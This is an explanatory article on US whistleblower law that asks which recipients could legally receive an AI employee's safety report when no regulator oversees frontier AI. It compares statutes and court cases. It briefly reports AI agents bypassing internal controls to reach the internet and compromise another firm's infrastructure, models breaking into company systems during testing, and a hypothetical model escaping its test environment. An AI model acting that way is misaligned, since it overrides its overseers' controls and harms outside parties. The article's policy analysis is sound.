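# Where AI Whistleblowers Can Report When No Regulator Is Responsible

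## What whistleblower laws protect and why the recipient matters

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who might act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to retaliate through dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other punishment, and give the employee a legal claim if it does. This protection has conditions, including who receives the report. Most laws list the people or bodies an employee may safely report to, such as a manager, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. An employee who takes the same facts to anyone else may have no protection.

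In long-regulated industries, limiting protection to reports made to listed recipients causes little trouble. An aircraft mechanic in the United States who sees a dangerous repair can go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which understands aircraft and can investigate and sanction an airline. At the end of 2026, no US federal agency has general authority over the safety of the most capable AI models. An employee who sees a danger at one of the companies that train these models, which several laws call "frontier developers", may find nobody who can both receive the report under legal protection and act on it.

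Suppose an engineer works at a frontier developer in California whose staff already use a new model in their own work, though no customer has access to it. From what the engineer has seen, the model can leave its test environment, the closed-off computers where the company runs its trials, and reach other systems. The engineer may be mistaken. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the engineer knows of no law the company is breaking.

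The case has real parallels. OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the start-up Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Anthropic has disclosed that some of its Claude models broke into the computer systems of three companies while it was testing the models' cybersecurity skills. In both cases the developer told the public, whereas in the engineer's case only insiders know so far. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that insiders matter most here because catastrophic risks could emerge long before a company releases a model, and because outsiders have hardly any other way to learn whether a company is keeping to its voluntary safety standards.

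### The four questions

Every whistleblower law specifies who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, observes that existing laws tend to protect a disclosure only if its topic qualifies and the whistleblower has followed the established reporting procedure. A report on a qualifying topic can therefore lose its protection if it goes to the wrong recipient.

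Most laws cover all of an organisation's employees, and the usual dispute is whether to cover contractors too. Bommasani and colleagues expect that covering them would strengthen accountability but require the developer to set up extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, would also include subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns. The engineer would be covered as a direct employee, but an outside tester who had seen the same model do the same thing might not be.

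Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of a violation of law, while others also cover serious dangers whether or not anyone has broken a rule. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a company that deploys a model even though its own tests found that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who warned the government would have no claim under California's general whistleblower statute unless the deployment broke a law or regulation, though a newer California law on frontier AI covers some dangers of this kind. The same limit applies to reports that a company ignored its own safety policy, which may be reckless but legal. Under either type of law, whistleblowers do not have to be right. They typically need only reasonable cause to believe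 the allegation, which the employee in this example probably has.

Whistleblowers usually seek a remedy through a lawsuit or a complaint to an agency, and those who succeed get money or their old job back. The agency that hears the complaint may not be the one that deals with the danger. In aviation, as Wilson and colleagues describe, an employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, while the FAA investigates the safety problem itself. OSHA can be very slow. Its investigation of the complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years. Even a quick remedy repairs only the employee's loss, so an AI engineer could win reinstatement and back pay while the model they reported is still running.

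The United States has no general statute that answers the four questions for private-sector workers. LawAI explains that no federal law protects them by default, although Congress has written separate protections for particular industries and subjects, including railways, food, aviation, nuclear power and mining. State law offers some protection. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states whose courts limit an employer's freedom to dismiss workers when the dismissal violates public policy, but courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, which the engineer cannot do. Even with a lawyer's help, employees have trouble predicting how such a case will end because so much depends on how a particular court reads the facts.

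### Employer, public authority and public

A whistleblower can turn to the employer, to a public authority or to the public. Laws treat these recipients very differently.

Most people think first of reporting to their employer. An internal channel may be a manager, a compliance office or an anonymous line to the board. It appeals to the engineer because the people who receive the report have access to the model and could restrict it the same afternoon, but they may also be the people who decided to use it. When Transformer looked at OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy in late 2025, it found that the company's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the report's allegations.

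A competent authority is a public body with the legal power to investigate the reported matter or order a remedy. Many public bodies that take an interest in AI lack this power. A testing institute, for example, may know a great deal about models but have no power over the companies that make them. Even a body with legal power may lack technical expertise, as when a prosecutor can issue subpoenas but has no staff who can read a training log.

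Disclosure to the public usually means disclosure to the press, but Wilson and colleagues define it as disclosure to anyone outside both the company and the relevant government bodies, so an engineer who describes a problem to a university researcher or a campaign group has gone public even if nothing is published. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked extensively with whistleblowers and finds that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel and fail, and only then approach the media or legislators.

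### Why laws steer reports to named recipients

Lawmakers have reasons for protecting a report to a regulator more readily than the same report to a newspaper.

The recipient matters partly because reports need to be verified. The law requires only a reasonable belief, so some protected reports will be wrong. A body with expertise and access to the company can test a claim before anyone acts on it, so a false alarm leads only to an inquiry. If a newspaper publishes the same false claim, it may harm the company far more, and a later correction will not undo all of the harm. LawAI argues that a formal reporting process also gives whistleblowers some assurance that their information will reach the body best equipped to respond, and that a convenient default route makes them more likely to come forward.

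In AI, confidentiality is probably the main reason the recipient matters. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Federal trade-secret law already reflects this concern. Since 2016 it has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer, who suspects no violation, cannot count on that immunity.

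Wilson and colleagues think that companies overstate this risk. They found few examples of whistleblowers who revealed trade secrets, and they note that the result of a safety test may not be a secret even when the method is. Their argument seems right but incomplete. The engineer could say that the model gets out of its test environment and leave out how the company trained it. But people might not believe this without evidence, and the evidence that would persuade an expert (logs, code, the layout of the internal network) is the material that the company has the best grounds for keeping confidential, so the recipient's ability to keep secrets matters more when it needs to verify more of the claim.

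Internal reporting also lets a company fix a problem early, without the financial and reputational damage of a public disclosure. Wilson and colleagues expect companies to correct course sooner as a result, but they add that employees must have somewhere else to go if the company fails to respond. On this reading, steering employees to report internally first works only if they can then report elsewhere, because a manager who knows that an engineer can go to a regulator has a reason to listen.

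Steering reports to the company or an authority also has a drawback, since it lets them control what everyone else learns. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policy on what developers disclose about their models often prioritize openness to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify technological harms, especially where government resources are limited. Their recommendation concerns company disclosures, not whistleblowing, but the weaker an authority is, the harder it is to justify sending it every report.

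These arguments all assume a recipient with the standing to receive the report, the knowledge to check it and the power to act on it. Aviation has such a recipient. Where none exists, the channel still restricts the employee but doesn't provide the benefits that were supposed to justify the restriction.

### US bodies that touch frontier AI at the end of 2026

Merken and Scarcella identify the main federal bodies that can act on particular kinds of harm from a frontier developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known dangers in a product. The Justice Department could use fraud, securities and computer-crime laws if a company recklessly or knowingly let its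 system commit a crime. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models but cannot order a developer to change one.

The engineer's discovery falls outside all of them, because no investor has lost money, no consumer has heard a false promise, and no crime has taken place. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if it involves no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific trigger.

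The White House has more influence than this list suggests. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls what has grown out of the order a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That influence concerns release, however, and the engineer's model is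 in use without having been released. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so an employee could hardly report a breach of its terms. Conner also listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have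 minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The engineer might well want to talk to the safety team, the auditor or the committee, but none of the five commitments provides a channel for employees' reports, and all of them remain voluntary.

Congress could solve this problem by creating a regulator. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals, none of which is law, that would place one in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

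### Missing, weak and unprotected recipients

A report like the engineer's can come to nothing for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The law may not protect this kind of report, no matter who receives it. For example, if the only statutes that apply cover violations of law, an engineer with no violation to report is unprotected whichever office they choose. Only a legislature can fix this, by naming a recipient and widening what people may report to it.

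A weak recipient is one that an employee can safely report to but that lacks the power or expertise to act. It might be a manager whom the executives overrule, or a government office that can receive the report but cannot demand to see the model and has nobody who would understand it. This failure is easy to overlook because the employee reported to the right place and kept their job, so the law appears to have worked. Fixing it requires giving the recipient legal powers, technical staff and money, and more protection against retaliation would not help.

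An unprotected recipient could do something useful with a report, but the law does not protect the employee who makes it. A team of government testers might understand the engineer's evidence within an hour, but if the law does not protect reports to that team, the company may be free to dismiss the engineer for making one. The same problem arises with a newspaper that could force the company to respond within a day. Lawmakers can fix this by extending protection to reports made to an existing recipient, but they have to decide whether that recipient can verify a claim and keep a secret.

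The same body can belong in different categories for different reports. The SEC is a protected and powerful recipient for an employee who reports that a company has defrauded its investors, but it has no evident power over a model that can leave its test environment. These distinctions are hard for employees to see. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who knew of no government mechanism for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed".

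## How US laws tied protection to named recipients, 1978 to 2022

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time, usually with a new list of recipients for each law. The lists in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) vary widely. An employee who reports money laundering can go to the Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General, any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress or a supervisor. The antitrust law names only the federal government and people inside the company with authority over the employee or authority to address misconduct. Two laws on asbestos in schools are much broader. One protects a person who gives information about a possible violation to anyone, and the other protects an employee who brings an asbestos problem to the public's attention. Both apply only to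 state and local education agencies, which have few trade secrets.

In dangerous industries, Congress has usually tied whistleblower protection to a regulator that already existed. The protection laws could say little about what the regulator should do with a report, because other laws had already given it its powers.

### Nuclear power and aviation

In November 1978 Congress added a whistleblower provision, now section 211 (42 U.S.C. § 5851), to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It covers companies that hold or seek a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), along with their contractors. The 1978 version protected employees who began, testified in or took part in a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or who took part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. It did not mention employees who raised concerns with their employer.

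Charles Atchison lost his case because of that omission. He inspected welds for Brown & Root, the main contractor at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, and his job was to file an internal report whenever he found work that did not meet the contract's specifications. The Fifth Circuit's opinion, which Koester (1984) attached to a letter to the NRC, describes three incidents in March and April 1982. In the first, Atchison noticed defective welds outside his assigned area. His superior told him that he was thought to be exceeding his duties, although a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. The company fired him in April because, according to a manager's memorandum, he would not limit the scope of his responsibility.

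The Labor Department ruled for Atchison, but the Fifth Circuit set that ruling aside in December 1984. It held that the act protected employees who took information to the government, not those who reported only to their employer. The judges read "any other action" to mean something like the formal proceedings listed before it. They also pointed to a mine safety law, amended a year before the nuclear provision, that expressly protects a miner who notifies the mine's operator of a danger. This suggested that Congress would have named the employer as a recipient if it had wanted to. Atchison's lawyer had argued that the company fired him for threatening to go to the NRC, but no evidence showed that the managers knew of the threat.

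Another employer, Kansas Gas and Electric, was fighting a similar claim over an employee named James Wells. Three days after the ruling, Koester, the company's vice president for nuclear, sent the decision to the NRC and asked the agency to drop or suspend a penalty proceeding against the company. The Tenth Circuit ruled against Kansas Gas and Electric in 1985. According to a Supreme Court document that FindLaw reproduces, the court accepted that the statute's wording did not clearly cover internal complaints but thought the law's purpose and history justified including them.

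In 1992, Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act to protect nuclear workers who report alleged violations to their employer, and put such reports first on the list of protected acts. Until then, whether an inspector was protected for telling a manager about a bad weld could depend on the federal circuit. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) explains that the amendment ratified the view of several appeals courts and the Secretary of Labor that these reports were protected. The department's staff warned that the change settled the matter only for nuclear cases and left the same dispute open under environmental laws. Under the NRC's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, an employee may now give information about alleged violations to the Commission or to the employer.

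Section 211 also separates the safety problem from the employee's retaliation claim, so a hazard may still be fixed even if the claim fails. When an employee files a retaliation complaint, the Labor Secretary must notify the NRC. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the employment case is pending. If the Labor Secretary finds no retaliation, the NRC must disregard that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists.

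Aviation workers got their own law in April 2000. *Title 49, § 42121* of the U.S. Code protects them when they give information to "the employer or Federal Government" about an actual or alleged violation of the FAA's rules or another federal law on aviation safety. Congress again used documents issued by the regulator to define the covered employers. The law originally covered airline employees, and a December 2020 amendment added employees of companies that hold FAA certificates for designing and producing aircraft, and of those companies' contractors and suppliers.

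The Labor Department handles the retaliation complaint but must send the FAA the allegations and the substance of the supporting evidence. Since 2024 the FAA has also been able to fine an employer that disobeys a Labor Department order, such as an order to reinstate the worker.

In both industries the regulator, besides receiving reports, issues the licences and certificates that determine which employers the law covers and writes the rules that determine much of what counts as a violation. A frontier developer holds no federal licence to train models, and few federal safety rules apply to what it does with them. Congress could not protect the engineer by copying section 211 and replacing "nuclear" with "AI", because the copied law would refer to licences and rules that do not exist.

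### The broader rule for federal employees

In the same autumn as the nuclear provision, Congress gave federal employees a much freer choice of recipient. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 forbids agencies to punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law or of certain other kinds of wrongdoing. It also covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*), even if no law is broken.

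For most information the statute names no recipient, so a federal employee can be protected after telling a journalist, a campaign group or a neighbour. The choice narrows only when a statute specifically bars employees from disclosing the information or an executive order keeps it secret. The employee can still report it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal workers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened the rule by changing "a disclosure" to "any disclosure", and it let more employees bring their own cases before the board that hears federal employment disputes. A separate law, with its own list of recipients, covers employees of federal contractors.

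Letting employees choose whom to report to makes particular sense when the employer is the government, because a rule that protected only reports to federal agencies might send an employee back to the agency at fault. It also means, oddly, that a government tester at CAISI who saw the engineer's model leave its test environment would be freer to choose a recipient than the engineer, as long as no statute specifically barred the disclosure.

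Bullock and Arnold suggested that California consider the federal danger standard for AI workers, but recommended a secure government hotline or office instead of the open choice of recipient that goes with that standard in federal law. A legislature worried about trade secrets could adopt the standard alone, protecting reports of dangers that break no law while still naming who may receive them.

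### The Sarbanes-Oxley list

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, covers public companies in every industry, though only for reports about fraud and securities violations. The U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1514A* protects an employee who gives information to any of these recipients:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member of Congress or any committee of Congress
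- a person with supervisory authority over the employee, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct"

The list covers federal regulators other than the SEC, even those with no power over the fraud, so an employee who picks the wrong one keeps the protection. An agency that only tests products or gives advice may not count, however, because the text requires a "regulatory or law enforcement" agency. The list also omits state regulators and the press, and two Boeing auditors later lost their case because they had spoken to a newspaper.

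Even the reference to Congress was disputed. The White House at first read it as protecting only people who assisted an investigation that Congress had already begun. A lawmaker objected in the Congressional Record that most whistleblowers reveal fraud that few people know about, so they come forward before any investigation and may cause one. The statute's awkward wording helps explain the dispute. It protects an employee who acts to provide information "or otherwise assist in an investigation", which could suggest that the information must also be part of an investigation. But the next words distinguish information provided to Congress from an investigation conducted by Congress, which favours protecting employees who report to Congress before an investigation begins.

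Whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers an AI developer depends mainly on how the developer raises money. The act covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, along with subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts, so it covers Google and Meta. A privately held developer falls outside that definition but might be covered as a contractor. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a public company's contractor may not retaliate against its own employees for whistleblowing. The justices noted that contractors, including the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had taken part in Enron's fraud. It is much less clear that merely selling public companies access to a model makes a developer a contractor in this sense.

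An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Secretary, and can go to federal court if the Secretary takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision. A successful employee can get reinstatement, back pay with interest and litigation costs. The filing deadline mattered a great deal to the employee in the leading case on Dodd-Frank.

### Dodd-Frank and the employee who told only his managers

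The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, offers securities whistleblowers better terms. They can go straight to federal court without first going to the Labor Department, have six years to sue by default, and can recover double back pay. If their original information leads to successful SEC enforcement, they can also receive 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions the SEC collects.

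Paul Somers was a vice president from 2010 to 2014 at Digital Realty, which owns and develops data centres. According to the US Supreme Court's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), he alleged that the company dismissed him shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, although nothing had stopped him from doing so. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to supervisors, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline, so he had to rely on Dodd-Frank.

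Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. A later part of the same section forbids retaliation against a whistleblower for several kinds of conduct, including any disclosure that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects. Somers argued that this provision covered his report to management. He said the definition applied only to the financial awards, and that "whistleblower" had its ordinary meaning in the part about retaliation.

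The SEC had come to the same view. Its draft rule followed the statutory definition, but its final rule protected employees from retaliation even if they had never contacted the agency. Lower courts disagreed. In 2013, the Fifth Circuit held that employees had to report to the SEC to be protected from retaliation. The Second Circuit did not require such a report in its 2015 ruling, and the Ninth Circuit sided with Somers.

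All nine justices ruled against him. They held that courts must follow a statute's definition of a term, and Congress had written that this one applied throughout the section. The court also compared another part of Dodd-Frank, which protects consumer finance workers whether they report to their employer or to a government authority. Because Congress had used two different rules in one act, judges could not treat them as the same. The court gave no weight to the SEC's contrary rule because the text was clear.

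The federal government, which supported Somers, objected that this reading gave the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley almost no effect. The court replied that the reference still protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager and is punished for telling the manager. That can easily happen because the SEC must keep whistleblowers' identities secret, so the employer may know only about the internal report.

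The court supported this reply with the government's own figure that about 80 percent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. The figure shows that people report to both, but it covers only those who went on to the SEC, so it cannot show how many employees were dismissed before they got that far. It also suggests that most successful whistleblowers begin by reporting inside the company, a stage at which Dodd-Frank does not protect them.

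Somers also argued that other rules require lawyers and auditors to report certain matters internally before reporting them externally, so an employer could fire them before they do. The court answered that Dodd-Frank protects them as soon as they tell the SEC, that Sarbanes-Oxley covers them in the meantime, and that Somers had not shown that Congress worried about fast retaliation. This reading of the text is hard to fault, but an auditor who follows the required order can still lose Dodd-Frank's better remedy.

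The ruling could also protect some people by accident. The government gave the example of an employee who told the SEC in 2012 about insider trading at a previous company, then lost a different job in 2017 for reporting accounting fraud to a supervisor. That employee might be able to sue under Dodd-Frank, while a colleague who had made only the second report could not. The court declined to decide the point. It noted that Somers's reading could also have a strange result, because an employee who told the FBI about a co-worker's drug dealing might count as a securities whistleblower.

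Businesses got a mixed result. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition because it expected a wider one to bring more costly lawsuits. Commentators pointed out that employees might now go straight to the SEC, and companies would then lose the chance to fix problems quietly. A well-advised employee would at least contact the SEC before or at the same time as telling a manager. The case shows a risk for anyone drafting an AI law, because a definition near the start of a bill can exclude a recipient named later in it.

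### California and New York

State laws matter more to AI workers than federal laws because they apply regardless of the employer's industry or whether it is listed on a stock market. LawAI calls California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for employees at frontier companies, most of which are headquartered there.

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, to the employee's own managers, and to colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the violation. The agency can be local, state or federal, and the section does not require it to have power over the matter. The section also protects testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee because it believes the employee has made or may make such a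 report, and it may not adopt a policy that prevents these reports.

California's section 1102.5 protects employees who report to a wide range of recipients, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Any state or federal statute counts, so each new legal duty on AI developers automatically expands what employees can report.

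The section also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials may shield that employee from a lawsuit, but it does not protect against dismissal. An employee may therefore be safer describing a violation than handing over the logs that prove it.

Before its 2022 amendment, New York's whistleblower law protected employees only if an actual violation of law had occurred and they had notified their employer before going to a public body, according to Law and the Workplace's *New York Department of Labor Issues Required Posting for Expanded Whistleblower Protection* (2022). Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022), now protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law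 or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and many independent contractors, so an outside tester could qualify.

Under section 740 an employee may disclose the problem, or threaten to disclose it, to a supervisor or a "public body". The definition of a public body is very broad:

- Congress, any state legislature and any elected local body, including individual members and their staff
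- any federal, state or local court, and any jury
- any federal, state or local regulatory, administrative or public agency
- any law enforcement agency, prosecutor's office or police officer
- any department of the executive branch at any level of government
- any division, board, office, committee or commission of these bodies

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, section 740 does not require the agency that receives a report to regulate anything. A government body that only studies or tests AI would qualify, but a newspaper or a university researcher acting in a private capacity would not.

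An employee who wants to go to a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law does not define how long that is. The requirement falls away in five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
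- the conduct could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to the employee or someone else
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem

These exceptions make it much less dangerous to require employees to report to their employer first, but employees must judge for themselves whether an exception applies. An employee who wrongly decides that a danger is imminent and goes straight to an agency could lose protection for a report that would have been protected a week later. A court may also order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if it finds that a retaliation claim had no basis in law or fact.

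### The engineer's position under each law

The engineer believes that a model already in use inside the company can leave its test environment and reach other systems, but knows of no law the company is breaking. The table applies each statute to a report of that concern.

| Law | Is there a recipient? | Does the report qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: section 211 | No, because the developer has no tie to a nuclear licence | No |
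| Aviation: 49 U.S.C. 42121 | No, because the developer has no tie to an FAA certificate | No |
| Federal employee acts of 1978 and 1989 | No, because the engineer works for a private company | The danger might qualify if a federal employee reported it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, at a public company: a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress or a supervisor | No, without fraud or a securities violation |
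| Dodd-Frank | Yes, but only the SEC | No, without a securities violation |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes: any government agency, a manager or an internal investigator | No, without reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or rule |
| New York section 740 | Yes, if the law covers the engineer's job: a supervisor or any public body | Probably, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |

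Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California's statute all name recipients the engineer could report to, but none of them protects this report. Adding more agencies to their lists would not help, because the engineer has no violation to report.

New York's law comes closest, although an engineer in California could not rely on it. For a colleague doing the same job in New York, the dispute would probably be over the word "specific". The company could say that nothing has gone wrong and that the model's ability to reach other systems is only a possibility. The colleague would have a stronger case with a record of particular machines the model had reached and a plausible account of the harm it could do there. Reasonable belief is enough, so the colleague would not have to prove that the harm was certain.

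The colleague would then have to decide whether to tell a supervisor first. The exception for supervisors who already know would probably apply if the supervisor had approved the model's internal use after seeing the same evidence and refused to reconsider. Otherwise, unless the danger was already imminent, the colleague would have to raise the matter internally and wait a reasonable time while the model stayed in use.

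After that, the colleague could report to any of thousands of public bodies, from a congressional office to a local police officer, with the same protection under section 740. The section doesn't give any of them the power to inspect the model or order the company to stop using it.

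## Reports to the press and to legislators

New York's section 740 would protect the engineer's colleague for writing to a congressional office but not for calling a newspaper. Most US whistleblower laws for private companies don't cover reports to the press, and only some cover reports to legislators. But when no regulator has authority over a problem, a journalist or legislator may be the only outsider who can make a frontier developer respond, because companies find it hard to ignore a published story or a letter from members of Congress.

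### Boeing's auditors and the air marshal

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann worked in a Boeing group that audited the company's computer controls for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Ninth Circuit's *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011) describes how both men began complaining to managers in February 2007. They objected that outside contractors helped design and audit the same controls, and they believed unauthorised users could alter the audit ratings. A reporter from the Seattle Post-Intelligencer left them messages in April, but they did not reply because they hoped to resolve the matter internally. Neumann talked to her in late May, when she came to his home. Tides sent her emails and company documents in July, after a performance review he thought unfounded. Boeing monitored their work computers, found their contact with the reporter and dismissed both men that autumn for releasing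 information without permission.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who provides information, or causes someone else to provide it, but only "when the information or assistance is provided to" a recipient on its list. The auditors argued that a newspaper article may cause information to reach Congress or a regulator, both of which are on the list. The Ninth Circuit replied that a disclosure to almost anyone would count by this logic, and the list would have no purpose. The judges also cited a Senate report as evidence that Congress meant to protect reports to people with the capacity or authority to act on them.

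The act did cover the auditors' earlier complaints to their managers, but their claim still failed because they had also gone to the newspaper. An employer can defeat a Sarbanes-Oxley claim with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A leak that breaks company rules can supply that evidence, so an employee who makes a protected report and then an unprotected one may lose protection for the first. An advocacy group, the National Whistleblowers Center, had suggested that a separate paragraph of the act might protect disclosures to the media, but the court left that question open because the auditors had not relied on that paragraph.

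Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, also complained to his employer before he spoke to a reporter. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals in July 2003 about a plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save on hotel bills, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. He then told an MSNBC reporter. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. It fired MacLean in April 2006, after he admitted he had been the source.

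The law for federal employees protects "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing or danger and does not specify a recipient, so the government did not argue that a reporter was the wrong person to tell. It relied on an exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the court held that regulations were not "law" for this purpose, because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence when it wanted to include them. The court added that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the whistleblower statute by issuing a regulation that prohibited whistleblowing. It also held that the statute behind the TSA's regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it only required the agency to write them and left it considerable discretion over what they should prohibit. Two of the nine justices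 dissented, but only on this last point.

The government warned that this reading would let each of the TSA's 60,000 employees decide what to reveal about aviation security. The court called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the President to address. Nearly nine years after his dismissal, MacLean still had not fully won his case, since a lower court had sent it back to the employment board to decide whether his disclosure met the statute's other requirements.

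MacLean's success depended on who employed him as well as on what he disclosed. His statute would not have denied the Boeing auditors protection merely because they went to a newspaper. A marshal working under Sarbanes-Oxley's wording would have lost, however serious the danger and however quickly the story led the agency to reverse its decision. The engineer at a private developer has no statute worded to cover "any disclosure" and can use the Sarbanes-Oxley list only if fraud is involved.

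### The First Amendment and labour law

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing an employee for speaking to a newspaper. Even public employees have limited protection, because in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court excluded statements they make as part of their official duties. A legislature can protect private employees by statute. Connecticut, for example, allows them to sue an employer that disciplines them for some speech that the First Amendment would protect against the government.

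The First Amendment protects the newspaper more than it protects the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster that aired an illegally recorded telephone call, because the call concerned a public matter and the broadcaster had played no part in the recording. That ruling does not protect a source from being fired. California also has a shield law that helps journalists refuse to identify sources. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites.

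An engineer who goes to the press in California may therefore depend more on anonymity than on employment law for protection. But an employer can look for the source without the journalist's help, as Boeing did by searching its own systems. At an AI company, so few people may know about a particular test that an accurate story could identify the source.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions, which can include talking to the press. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. An employee acting alone can also be protected when trying to organise colleagues or raising a complaint on their behalf, but generally not when speaking only for themselves.

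Legal protection also depends on what the employees speak out about. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a dispute with their employer handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissals. If the engineer and two colleagues told a reporter that their employer punishes staff who raise safety concerns, they would have a plausible claim, because how a company treats its staff is a working condition. Their claim would be much weaker if they said only that a model could get out of its test environment and harm outsiders. They could try to connect that risk to their working conditions, perhaps by explaining that managers had ordered them to keep working with a system they considered unsafe, but the company would still have a strong objection if they revealed its technical secrets.

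### When a report to Congress is protected

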